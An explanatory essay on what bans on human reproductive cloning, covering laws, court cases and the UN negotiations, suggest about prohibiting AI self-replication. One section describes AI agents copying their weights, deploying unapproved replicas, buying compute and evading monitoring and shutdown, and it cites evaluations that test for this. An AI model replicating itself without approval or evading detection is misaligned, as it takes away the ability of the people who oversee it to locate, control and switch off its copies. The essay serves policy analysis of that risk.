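# What cloning bans teach about prohibiting AI self-replication

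## Human cloning, AI self-replication and why they are compared

Human reproductive cloning means making a child who has the same nuclear genes as another person, living or dead. Many countries forbid it, the United Nations General Assembly condemned it in a 2005 declaration, and there is no reliable report of a cloned person. AI self-replication means an AI system setting up a working copy of itself on other hardware by its own actions. Some people who want to prohibit AI self-replication, or at least unapproved forms of it, cite human cloning as a technology that governments and scientists could have developed but chose not to.

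### How nuclear transfer works

Most of the debate about human cloning concerns one technique, nuclear transfer. Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used it to produce Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The general procedure below follows the National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), and the details about Dolly come from the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly* and from National Museums Scotland.

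1. Scientists take an egg cell and remove its chromosomes, which carry nearly all of its genes. Dolly's egg came from a Scottish Blackface ewe.
2. They replace the chromosomes with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to clone. The cell can come from a living animal, from a laboratory culture or from frozen tissue, so the donor may be dead. Dolly's donor cell came from the mammary gland of a six-year-old Finn Dorset sheep.
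3. They stimulate the egg. In some cases it starts to divide and becomes an embryo. The Roslin team confirmed normal development at six days.
4. They transfer the embryo to the womb of a surrogate mother.
5. If the pregnancy lasts, she gives birth. Dolly arrived on 5 July 1996 with a white face, an early sign of success, since a lamb related to her Blackface surrogate would have had a black one.

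The name of the technique is slightly misleading. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* points out that in the second step the Roslin team used an electric pulse to fuse a whole mammary cell with the emptied egg, rather than extracting the cell's nucleus.

Ian Wilmut's team fused 277 eggs with mammary cells, obtained 29 embryos fit for transfer and placed them in 13 ewes, of which one became pregnant. The team published the result in *Nature* in February 1997 as *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*. Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, give the success rate as either 0.36% or 3.4%, which correspond to one lamb from 277 fused eggs and one from 29 embryos. They count 56 species and subspecies in which nuclear transfer has led to a live birth or hatching, beginning with two kinds of frog in 1957.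 Published success rates still average 3% or less, although experiments have raised them above 23% in mice and cattle. Companies in several countries now clone livestock, polo horses and pets for paying customers.

The evidence that the technique would work in people is indirect. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely sets it out in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020). In 2013, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon cloned human embryos and derived stem cells from them. Other laboratories quickly repeated the work. In January 2018, a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned from body cells, with about 80 embryos leading to six pregnancies and two live births. As far as Greely could tell, nobody had transferred a cloned human embryo to a womb, so nobody knows how often such a pregnancy would succeed or what harm it would do.

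A clone is also not an exact copy of its donor. The egg contributes a little DNA of its own, in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The National Research Council adds that differences in the womb, nutrition and upbringing would probably make a clone and its donor less alike than identical twins, because the two grow up at different times. In theory, only the supply of eggs and of women to carry the pregnancies limits how many clones one donor could have.

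### Reproductive cloning, research cloning and heritable genome editing

Research cloning follows the first three steps above, but researchers do not transfer the embryo to a womb. When it is five or six days old, they take cells from its interior and grow them into a line of embryonic stem cells, which can develop into every type of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to make transplant tissue with a patient's own genes, so that the patient's immune system would not reject it.

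Reproductive cloning and research cloning raise different objections. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* lists safety, identity and the treatment of children as commodities for reproductive cloning, and the moral status of the embryo, weighed against the relief of suffering, for research cloning. But because both begin with nuclear transfer, the US Congress considered bills that would have banned them together. The vocabulary became part of the dispute. Supporters of the research often spoke of "therapeutic cloning", while the National Research Council preferred "nuclear transplantation to produce stem cells", which avoids the word cloning. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) kept the word in both of its terms, "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research".

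Part of the scientific demand for research cloning later shifted to induced pluripotent stem cells. These are ordinary body cells, usually from skin, that researchers have returned to a state like that of embryonic stem cells. Shinya Yamanaka first made them from mouse cells in 2006, and human versions followed a year later. Like stem cells from cloned embryos, they carry the patient's own genes, but making them requires no eggs or embryos.

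Heritable genome editing differs from reproductive cloning in its starting material and its aim. Scientists alter the DNA of an embryo, an egg or a sperm, in recent work with a tool called CRISPR, and the resulting child passes the change on to its descendants. The child has two genetic parents and is not a copy of anyone. Like reproductive cloning, genome editing produces a child only if the embryo is transferred to a womb, which is the fourth step in cloning.

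| Practice | Starting material | Nuclear genes | Transfer to a womb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Emptied egg and a body cell | Those of one existing or dead person | Yes |
| Research cloning | Emptied egg and a body cell | Those of one existing or dead person | No |
| Heritable genome editing | Embryo, egg or sperm | A new combination from two parents, with a deliberate change | Yes |

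### What a copy of an AI model is

A trained AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training and stored as a file. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, in practice specialised chips with a lot of memory, along with software that feeds it inputs and handles its outputs. A model running in this way is called a running instance, and one file can supply any number of them. Training a large model is slow and expensive, but copying one is comparatively cheap and the copy is exact, as Hintze (2026) emphasises in *Self-Replicating Language Models*.

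An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands or opening web pages. A full copy of an agent therefore needs more than the model's weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, with its weights, application code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. Many agents run on machines that do not hold their weights. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe agents they built for the evaluation group METR, which were programs that sent requests to models on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers. Such an agent could start a second copy of its program, but both copies would stop if the company closed the account. According to Hintze, a model also cannot normally read its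 own weights. However, an agent with access to the file system that holds them could copy the file and start a new instance.

People copy models all the time. A company with millions of users runs many instances of the same model, adding more when demand rises and shutting some down when it falls. Engineers keep backups and move models between data centres. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot then recall the file. Software already does much of this copying automatically, following rules that engineers have set.

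The same *Framework* tests for self-replication in this setting. Its researchers gave an agent the commands for managing a cluster of computers and let it monitor its own service. When the service was overloaded, the agent could deploy a replica. A 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a scenario in which an automatic process keeps shutting down running services to free resources. An operator might want an agent to add capacity when a service is overloaded, and might well have told it to, but the agent would use much the same commands without that instruction. Unauthorised replication, which causes the most concern, therefore differs from ordinary scaling in who decided to make the copy and whether a responsible person approved it.

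When a person starts a copy of an AI system, somebody knows where it runs, pays for the hardware and can switch it off. This may not be true of a copy that the system starts by itself. Kinniment and colleagues were concerned with a wider ability they call autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a system earns money, buys computing power, installs its weights on new machines and changes its approach when one fails. They did not require the system to be able to steal its weights from its developer, since it could also get them after people leaked or stole them. They worried that the danger from such a system would be hard to bound, because any estimate would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years. Some copies might even train more capable successors. That would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, which differs from copying because a plain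 copy is no more capable than its original.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, arguing that monitoring the requests sent to a model and shutting down servers become ineffective once a system can replicate reliably, and that the copies best at evading detection would outcompete the rest. The first claim is plausible for copies on machines that nobody has identified, or whose owners refuse to act, but a copy on a known server can still be switched off. The second claim requires the copies to differ from one another. Hintze concludes that a model that only duplicates its file cannot evolve, and that it would have to retrain or otherwise alter its offspring to do so. Hintze also expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because of the computing power it needs, though better hardware and algorithms may change that.

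### Why cloning serves as a precedent

Human cloning interests people who want limits on AI because it looks feasible but is widely condemned and has apparently never been done. Takala and Häyry (2025), in *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, name fourteen countries that had legal bans within a year of the news about Dolly the sheep, and say that more than thirty others followed within a few years. Greely notes that some national bans were older than Dolly. Takala and Häyry know of no reliable report of a human clone, despite persistent claims by Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes in extraterrestrials. The case also seems to answer the familiar objection that whatever can be built will be built. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, responds to that objection in its *Reproductive Cloning Frequently Asked Questions* by saying that people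 in a democracy can agree on the rules they live under. Advocates of restrictions on AI face the same objection and would like to give the same reply.

The record is more mixed than this suggests. No worldwide treaty bans human cloning, because UN negotiations produced only a declaration. National laws vary. The Center for Genetics and Society counts bans in dozens of countries and nearly a dozen US states but none at the US federal level, and Greely found in 2020 that many countries had never banned the practice. The closest parallel to the cloning bans, the rule against heritable genome editing, failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

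### Kinds of rule, observance and compliance

People call many measures against cloning "bans", although their legal force differs greatly. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, while a declaration of the UN General Assembly states a position and binds no one. Takala and Häyry, for instance, write that UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, banned cloning at once after Dolly, but UNESCO adopted only a declaration in 1997, and no scientist could be prosecuted under it.

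A statute, or law passed by a legislature, can carry criminal penalties. Japan's parliament passed one on 17 July 2026 to prevent the birth of genetically edited "designer babies" (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). According to the newspaper Shimbun Akahata's *Genome Editing: Involve Those Affected* (2026), the law makes it an offence to transfer an edited embryo to the womb of a person or an animal in order to produce a child.

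A guideline sets out what a ministry, a funding agency or a professional body expects, and it usually binds only people who need that body's money or approval. Guidelines and statutes often work side by side. The news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that in October 2026 Japan's science ministry proposed revising five sets of research guidelines, including some on human embryos and stem cells, and withdrawing another, to fit the new law. In 2002 the United States had no federal cloning statute. The National Research Council found that federal rules on human research applied mainly to institutions that took federal money and to products that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency asserted authority over human cloning, but critics doubted that the courts would uphold it.

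A moratorium suspends an activity for a limited time. In July 2002, the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning and, by 10 votes to 7, a four-year moratorium on research cloning.

A rule can be observed without having any effect. Observance means only that the forbidden act does not happen, while compliance means that people refrain from it because of the rule. If no clinic in a country can clone a child, or no patient wants one to, a ban there is perfectly observed but may have changed nobody's conduct. To tell the two apart, we need some idea of what people would have done without the rule, which is hard to establish for cloning. Nobody has reliably reported a cloned child, either in the countries that ban the practice or in those that never did. Greely, who had expected at least a few people to announce an attempt, called their absence "a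 real mystery".

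## What exactly a cloning law forbids

Whether someone has broken a cloning law depends on how the law defines the forbidden act, and legislatures have defined it in many ways. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) compared thirty countries and found no two with identical rules. Most laws define the act by its technique, its result, its purpose, one step in the procedure, or some mixture of these.

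### Technique, result, purpose and step

The drafters of the British Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 meant to outlaw human cloning, and they defined it by technique. Section 3(3)(d), quoted in the Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning*, barred the licensing authority from approving "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from a cell of a person or of another embryo. But the Roslin team put Dolly's donor cell into an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo, so the clause did not describe what they did. A definition by technique makes clear to scientists what they may not do, but it covers only the methods its drafters thought of.

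The best-known definition by result comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. In January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly, it opened for signature a protocol to its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. Article 1 of the *Human Rights and Biomedicine (Additional Protocol)* (1998) prohibits interventions "seeking to create a human being genetically identical" to someone else, whether that other person is alive or dead. It defines "genetically identical" as "sharing with another the same nuclear gene set".

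The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998), which is not an authoritative interpretation, explains this phrase. The word "nuclear" excludes mitochondrial genes from the comparison. "The same gene set" allows for mutations that arise during development, since even natural identical twins may not match in every gene. The prohibition covers nuclear transfer and deliberately splitting an embryo to make identical people, but not twins born after hormone treatment for infertility.

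The protocol's drafters left the definition of "human being" to each country's law. When the Dutch government signed, it declared that it understood the term to mean only a person who has been born, which put research cloning outside the prohibition. A state that counts embryos as human beings could read the same article as a ban on research cloning too. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006) reports that supporters of a total ban rejected leaving the definition to each country when others suggested it at the United Nations.

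Some rules define the forbidden act by its purpose. Pattinson and Caulfield quote guidelines of the Indian Council of Medical Research, which prohibited "research on cloning with intent to produce an identical human being". The Dutch Embryo Act 2002 likewise forbids procedures whose purpose is to create genetically identical individuals. Such a rule can apply in the laboratory, before any pregnancy. It also treats two scientists differently if they do the same thing to an egg, one to obtain stem cells and the other to make a child. Their purposes may be hard to prove until somebody transfers an embryo. The protocol's ban also depends partly on purpose, because it prohibits interventions "seeking" to create a genetically identical person.

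The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) made it an offence to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The offence is defined by this step and does not mention cloning, although the word appears in the Act's title.

Drafters can also combine these elements. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposed a treaty that would require states to prohibit using nuclear transfer "or any other cloning technique" for the purpose of starting a pregnancy or another form of gestation. This wording names a technique, adds a general phrase to cover techniques not yet invented, and prohibits both when their purpose is to reach a specific step, the start of gestation.

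### How the British definition failed

Parliament passed the British Act of 2001 as an emergency measure to close a gap in an Act of 1990. The earlier Act had set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and had made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence. Section 1(1) defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" and extended the term to eggs that sperm had begun to fertilise. An embryo made by nuclear transfer never goes through fertilisation, so on a literal reading the 1990 Act did not apply to it.

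Ministers knew of the difficulty. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a health minister, later told the House of Lords that counsel had advised in 1997 that a court would follow the purpose of the Act rather than its literal words (Hansard, 2001). On that view, the Authority could license research cloning and refuse every application to clone a child. It had announced that it would refuse, and the British ban on reproductive cloning depended on that policy.

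Bruno Quintavalle, on behalf of the Pro-Life Alliance, asked the courts to declare that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. The Alliance was a pressure group opposed to all cloning and to destructive research on embryos. *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning and statutory interpretation* (Pattinson and Kind, 2017) explains that the group hoped to force Parliament to act, and that Parliament would then ban cloning for every purpose.

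He won in the High Court on 15 November 2001. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), Mr Justice Crane held that an embryo under the Act had to come from fertilisation, and that the product of nuclear transfer therefore did not count. As Lord Hunt told the Lords, anyone could now create a cloned embryo, for research or to make a child, without regulation under the Act.

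The government appealed but did not wait for the result. According to the Department of Health's explanatory notes, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, ministers introduced a bill on 21 November, the Lords took it through its remaining stages on 26 November, and the Commons dealt with it on 29 November. It received Royal Assent on 4 December, nineteen days after the judgment. The person who placed the embryo faced up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both. Lord Hunt said that a woman who took an active and knowing part might also be liable under the general criminal law.

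Lord Hunt gave two reasons for leaving "cloning" and "cell nuclear replacement" out of the wording of the offence. The science was moving fast and people used the terms in different senses, and the government wanted to stop doctors from implanting any embryo that did not come from a sperm and an egg. The bill did not ban research cloning, because ministers wanted to permit it under licence and hoped to win their appeal.

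The haste left the meaning of "embryo" unclear in the bill. In the Commons debate, recorded in Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, the Conservative Liam Fox asked whether the word meant the same as in the 1990 Act, and the minister, Hazel Blears, said that it did. But the High Court had just held that an embryo under the 1990 Act had to come from fertilisation, so the bill's embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" would be a contradiction in terms. Lord Hunt gave a better answer, pointing out that Mr Justice Crane had accepted that people would naturally call the product of nuclear transfer an embryo, at least from the two-cell stage, even though it fell outside the statutory definition.

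The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling on 18 January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the reversal on 13 March 2003, but the two courts interpreted the definition differently. According to Pattinson and Kind, the Court of Appeal read extra words into section 1(1), so that fertilisation had to be complete only for embryos produced by fertilisation. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), the Lords read the reference to fertilisation as specifying when the law starts to protect an embryo, with no bearing on how the embryo was created. They also rejected the Alliance's fallback argument that section 3(3)(d) prohibited the Dolly technique. Lord Bingham reasoned that the technique does not replace the nucleus of an embryo, since no embryo exists until the new nucleus is in place.

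The case for this result is that Parliament set out to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and a cloned embryo is one. Lord Bingham added that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because in 1990 it did not know they were possible. An opponent of the ruling disputed this account of what Parliament knew in the Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords*. Section 3(3)(d) gives the opponent some support, because its drafters had plainly considered one kind of cloning. Pattinson and Kind favour a broad reading of the Act but report that most academic commentators believe it did not cover the technique.

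The repair was also incomplete. The 1990 Act allowed an embryo to be kept for only 14 days after the gametes (egg and sperm) were mixed, but cloning doesn't involve mixing gametes. The Act also required written consent from people who provided gametes, but not from someone who gave a skin cell for cloning. The Authority had to fill these gaps with licence conditions. And as Kelly (2024) points out in *Applying Laws Across Time*, a court's reading of a statute normally applies to the past as well as the future. A scientist who relied on the High Court's ruling and cloned a research embryo without a licence in December 2001 might have learned in January 2002 that this had been a crime.

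The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 replaced the legal definition of an embryo with effect from 1 October 2009, and the law now applies to human embryos outside the body however they were produced. The 2008 Act also replaced the 2001 Act, which had described a forbidden embryo. It defines a "permitted embryo" instead and prohibits placing any other kind in a woman. A permitted embryo must come from a permitted egg and permitted sperm, nobody may have altered the nuclear or mitochondrial DNA of its cells, and it may contain only cells that arose by its own division.

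Such a list rules out techniques that its drafters never imagined, including useful ones, so it needs a way to add exceptions. The 2008 Act allowed ministers to permit, by regulation, treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Britain passed those regulations in 2015, and the Authority approved the first application to treat patients in 2017.

### Hard cases

The differences between the definitions matter most for cases close to the edge of what people mean by cloning.

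| Rule | Split embryo | Clone with one edited gene | Clone with mitochondria from another woman's egg | Embryo built from reprogrammed cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: a ban on nuclear transfer | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Result: the 1998 protocol | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Purpose: the Dutch Act of 2002 | Depends on the aim | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
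| Step: the British Act of 2001 | Left to the licensing authority | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Permitted list: the British Act of 2008 | Left to the licensing authority | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A fertility clinic might split a patient's only embryo to improve the chance of pregnancy. Peers had raised this case before the 2001 debate. Lord Hunt replied that the bill did not cover it, because a split embryo still originates in fertilisation, but that the Authority had said it would not license splitting for treatment. The 2008 permitted list seems to leave the case in the same position, since splitting alters no DNA and adds no cells. Under a definition by purpose, much depends on whether the clinic wanted identical children or just one healthy child. The protocol clearly prohibits splitting intended to produce identical people, but it may not apply if only one of the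 two embryos is ever born. If "human being" means someone who has been born, that child is not identical to any other human being.

Any test of genetic identity could miss an edited clone. If a scientist changes one gene in the donor cell before transferring its nucleus, the child and the donor no longer literally have "the same nuclear gene set". The explanatory report excuses mutations that arise during development, but it does not mention deliberate changes. A court might well dismiss the edit as an evasion. In a state that is also bound by the parent convention, the scientist would probably violate Article 13, which forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of descendants. The Canadian Assisted Human Reproduction Act 2004 avoids the problem by defining a clone by where its chromosomes came from. An embryo counts if, as a result of manipulation, it has a double set of chromosomes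 from a single person, fetus or embryo, so it still counts if one gene has been edited.

If the protocol had required all the genes to match, mitochondria would have created a much larger loophole. A man who cloned himself would need a woman's egg, and the child would carry some of her mitochondrial DNA. Pattinson and Kind note that the clone would receive mitochondria from both sources, because the Dolly technique fuses a whole body cell with the egg. The protocol closes this loophole by requiring only the nuclear genes to match. This wording also means that the protocol does not cover treatments for mitochondrial disease in which doctors combine the intended parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor. These treatments use or build on nuclear transfer, so a broad ban on the technique could stop them even though the child is nobody's clone.

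### The gap opened by cell reprogramming

Reprogrammed cells are the hardest case for laws that mention nuclear transfer or fertilisation. Scientists can grow a mouse entirely from induced pluripotent stem cells by a method called tetraploid complementation. They add the stem cells to an early embryo whose cells have four sets of chromosomes instead of two. The embryo's own cells form only the placenta and other supporting tissues, and the stem cells form the mouse's whole body. *Time to Reconsider Stem Cell Induction Strategies* describes this as a form of cloning with consequences for future legislation. If the stem cells came from an adult's skin, the newborn has that adult's nuclear genes, even though nobody removed an egg's nucleus or transferred a nucleus.

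Nobody appears to have tried this with human cells, and it might not work. According to *Research and therapy with induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)*, human stem cells in their usual state resemble a type of mouse cell that performs poorly in the procedure. Researchers can convert them to an earlier, "naive" state that may work better, but it is unclear by how much. The harder legal question is how to classify the result. A ban on nuclear transfer does not cover it. Under the British Act of 2001, the defence could have argued that the host embryo came from fertilisation and that the scientist had merely added cells to it. The condition about added cells in the 2008 Act rules out that argument.

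Bernard Lo, who chaired the working group on research standards for California's stem cell programme, and his colleagues proposed a wording to deal with reprogramming. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, the law would prohibit anyone from implanting in a human or animal uterus a "totipotent entity", meaning something that can develop into a complete organism, if it is "nearly identical genetically" to a person who exists or has existed. Lo and colleagues found that existing laws and recommendations variously referred to nuclear transfer, genetic identity, replication, the transfer of cloned cells to a womb or asexual reproduction. They argued that such limited rules could not keep up with new techniques. They took no position on whether society should permit cloning if it became safe, but they wanted the ban to last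 until there was both persuasive evidence of safety and public agreement, and not to lapse just because nobody had renewed it.

The proposal defines the banned act by a result and a step, and omits technique and intention. The word "nearly" covers the cases of the edited gene and the foreign mitochondria, but leaves somewhat unclear how close the match must be. The ban would not apply if a clinic split an embryo and implanted both halves together, because neither would yet resemble an existing person. It would apply if the clinic froze one half and implanted it after the other was born.

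Reprogramming may also make possible a child whom even this wording would not cover. Scientists hope to turn body cells into eggs and sperm, and Muralidharan and Savulescu (2025), in *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice*, consider the case where one person supplies both. The child would have a single genetic parent but would not be a copy, because the parent's genes would be shuffled as usual and the child would have only a 75% chance of inheriting at least one copy of any given gene. Muralidharan and Savulescu find that cloning laws in Australia and Singapore, and the wording of a 2003 US bill, would not apply, because a sperm does fertilise an egg. The British rule would apply, because it permits only eggs and sperm that come from ovaries and testes.

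Whether this counts as a loophole depends on what a cloning ban is for. The objection in the protocol's explanatory report is to one person choosing another's entire genetic make-up in advance, but chance would still determine much of this child's. Someone who objects to reproduction without a second parent would want the law to cover this case. A legislature has to decide which of these it objects to before it can settle the wording.

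### Implantation as a control point

The British Acts and the proposal by Lo and colleagues apply the prohibition to the transfer of an embryo to a womb. Prohibiting this step has practical advantages. Nobody can yet bring a human embryo to birth outside a womb, so anyone who wants a cloned child needs a transfer, however the embryo was made. The transfer is a physical procedure on a particular patient at a particular time, and it requires people trained in fertility medicine, who in Britain work under licence. If a child is born, a DNA test could compare the child with the suspected donor. Scientists who clone embryos for stem cells never transfer them, so a legislature can prohibit the step completely without stopping their research.

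However, a rule about one late step doesn't cover the steps before it. In the Lords, Baroness Knight of Collingtree complained that the 2001 bill would allow people to make cloned embryos, implant them in animals, grow them in artificial wombs or export them to clinics abroad. At the committee stage, also in Hansard (2001), another peer asked whether creating or keeping a cloned embryo would be an offence. He pointed out that a criminal attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". A scientist who stored cloned embryos and planned to implant them might therefore have committed no crime under the bill.

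The New Atlantis' *The Case Against Cloning-for-Biomedical-Research* argues that a ban on implanting cloned embryos is harder to enforce than it looks. Making a cloned embryo is the difficult part, while transferring one would probably differ little from an ordinary transfer in a fertility clinic. If cloned embryos became common in research, someone would eventually implant one, and they would be hard to catch because the American fertility industry is lightly regulated. Because the article regards embryos as human beings, it also objects that a law that lets scientists create cloned embryos but forbids anyone to implant them condemns every one of them to death. Only this second objection depends on an embryo's moral status.

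To solve the practical problem, Annas and colleagues had suggested that a country that allows research cloning could forbid anyone to freeze a cloned embryo, and forbid fertility doctors and embryologists to make or possess one. This would separate the people who have cloned embryos from the people who have patients. Enforcing these rules would require inspecting both laboratories and clinics, which is much more than a one-sentence offence of placing a cloned embryo in a woman would require.

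## The United Nations negotiations of 2001 to 2005

Between 2001 and 2005, governments at the United Nations tried to agree on a treaty against human cloning. Every delegation wanted to ban reproductive cloning, which leads to the birth of a cloned child. But like the British peers, they could not agree on whether to also ban research cloning, which stops at making cloned embryos. In March 2005, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

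### The narrow proposal

In November 1997, nine months after the news about Dolly, UNESCO's member states adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. Article 11, which Arsanjani quotes, rules out practices "contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning of human beings", and invites states to cooperate in identifying such practices and acting against them. The UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration in December 1998, but neither step created a legal obligation. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) also lists resolutions on cloning that the World Health Organization passed in 1997 and 1998. The only binding rules at the time were regional. By the time Langlois wrote, 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified its 1998 protocol against cloning, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers only the application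 of EU law.

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide convention against reproductive cloning. The matter seemed urgent because the Italian embryologist Severino Antinori had said he planned to clone a human being. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains why the proposal did not cover research cloning. Both governments prohibited research cloning at home, so they were not trying to protect it. They thought that a UN treaty needed broad consensus and that a ban on all cloning would not get it. They also thought that a ban on reproductive cloning would be valuable in itself and would give states a precedent and a structure for dealing with harder questions in human genetics later. In the meantime, each state could regulate research cloning as it wished.

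On 12 December 2001, the General Assembly set up a committee to consider the proposal, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The committee was open to all member states, and its first task was to agree on a negotiating mandate setting out what the treaty would cover. Delegates argued about the mandate for three years without agreeing on one. Costa Rica circulated a complete draft convention in April 2003, but formal negotiations on a treaty text never began.

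### The rival drafts

France and Germany had hoped that the United States would state its objections without blocking the treaty, but by early 2002 it was lobbying other delegations against their proposal. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that by that autumn about 40 countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning, enough to prevent a consensus. Two groups of states then submitted competing draft resolutions to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state has a vote.

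Costa Rica led the group that wanted a convention against all human cloning. The United States co-sponsored its draft, and the Holy See, a non-voting observer, supported it. Belgium led the other group, which included Britain, China and Japan. The Belgian draft would have required states to ban reproductive cloning and to choose between a ban, a moratorium and regulation for research cloning. In 2004, Belgium and its co-sponsors added that regulation must include strict controls to keep research results from advancing reproductive cloning. The Washington Times (2004) reported more than 60 co-sponsors for the Costa Rican draft that year and more than 20 for the Belgian one.

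The US delegate argued for a total ban on moral grounds on 22 October 2004, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 12th meeting* (2005). She said that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would in effect authorise scientists to create human embryos in order to destroy them. The Belgian delegate, Marc Pecsteen, had introduced the rival draft a day earlier and denied that it favoured research cloning. The draft acknowledged that states disagreed, and any state could still ban the practice. This did not satisfy governments that regard an embryo as a human being, because to them a treaty that leaves the choice to each state lets states permit the killing of human beings.

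The other main argument for a total ban concerned enforcement and did not depend on the moral status of an embryo. Archbishop Celestino Migliore, the Holy See's observer, pointed out that a cloned embryo would be indistinguishable from one made by in vitro fertilisation. According to the United Nations (2004), he concluded that a ban on reproductive cloning would be unenforceable if research cloning were allowed. The Philippine delegate added that research would perfect the technique and eventually produce millions of cloned embryos. She said that no amount of regulation could prevent someone from implanting at least one of them.

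Emyr Jones Parry, the British ambassador, replied that a partial ban was entirely possible, since Britain had one, and offered the British legislation as a model for other countries (United Nations, *Summary record of the 11th meeting*, 2005). That legislation had needed an emergency fix only three years earlier, and it depended on a licensing authority, which many countries did not have. Sierra Leone's delegate raised the problem of countries' differing capacities the next day, saying that rich countries might be able to prevent misuse but poor ones might not.

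Delegates from several African countries also feared that researchers would need huge numbers of eggs and get them from poor women. Jones Parry answered that Britain had created a bank to grow and share stem cells, so scientists would not have to clone a new embryo for every patient.

Jordan's delegate made the most effective argument against the total ban. He said that all states already agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, and that those insisting on a broader ban were sacrificing this agreement and leaving the cloning of human beings possible. Pecsteen warned that the states doing cloning research, whose membership mattered most, might not join a treaty that banned it. Jones Parry confirmed that Britain would neither negotiate nor sign such a convention.

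This reply greatly weakens the argument about enforcement. A total ban would keep cloned embryos from rogue doctors only if the countries with the relevant laboratories joined it, and Britain, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea opposed one. If they had stayed out, their scientists could have gone on making cloned embryos, and their governments would have had no treaty obligation to ban reproductive cloning either. Kenya's delegate almost conceded the point when she said that states with strong objections could decline to join.

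According to the Center for Genetics and Society, supporters of a total ban expected more countries to join them once serious negotiations began, and they wanted to arouse worldwide concern even if the negotiations failed. But many governments that wanted to ban reproductive cloning preferred no treaty to one that tolerated research cloning. Others preferred no treaty to one that prohibited research cloning, and each group was large enough to block a consensus.

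### From a treaty to a declaration

In November 2002, the Sixth Committee delayed its choice between the drafts by a year. By September 2003, a majority of states appeared to favour a mandate for a total ban. The committee normally decides substantive matters by consensus, but it can hold a vote, and Costa Rica's side believed it would win one.

The committee never voted on the drafts. On 6 November 2003, Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to adjourn the debate for two years. A United Nations press release summarises the speeches. Belgium's delegate called the delay unsatisfactory but thought it better than a divisive vote. Uganda, a member of the Islamic Conference and a co-sponsor of the total ban, opposed the motion and said the matter could not wait two years. Nigeria's delegate asked whether a four-year delay would come next. The committee adopted the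 motion by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, so it would have failed if one supporter had abstained.

The majority included governments with different aims. Britain and Singapore did not want negotiations that might lead to a ban on research cloning. France and Germany prohibited such research themselves but thought that a bitter quarrel over the purpose of the treaty would prevent progress. Arsanjani explains that insisting on consensus was a safe strategy for the Islamic Conference because it kept the organisation out of a dispute between powerful states with which its members had close relations. It also strengthened the organisation's position in separate negotiations on a treaty against nuclear terrorism, which it wanted the UN to adopt by consensus too.

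On 9 December 2003, the General Assembly took no action on the committee's recommendation to wait two years and instead decided, without a vote, to return to the subject in 2004.

The sides still disagreed after the extra year. President George W. Bush asked the General Assembly in September 2004 for a total ban. In October, China's delegate said that China would no longer object to including rules on research cloning in a convention against reproductive cloning. South Korea proposed a scientific conference and a further pause. With another vote due on 19 November, Italy suggested a declaration instead of a treaty, and the committee agreed to use the Italian text as a basis for further talks. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the United States then abandoned its campaign for a treaty.

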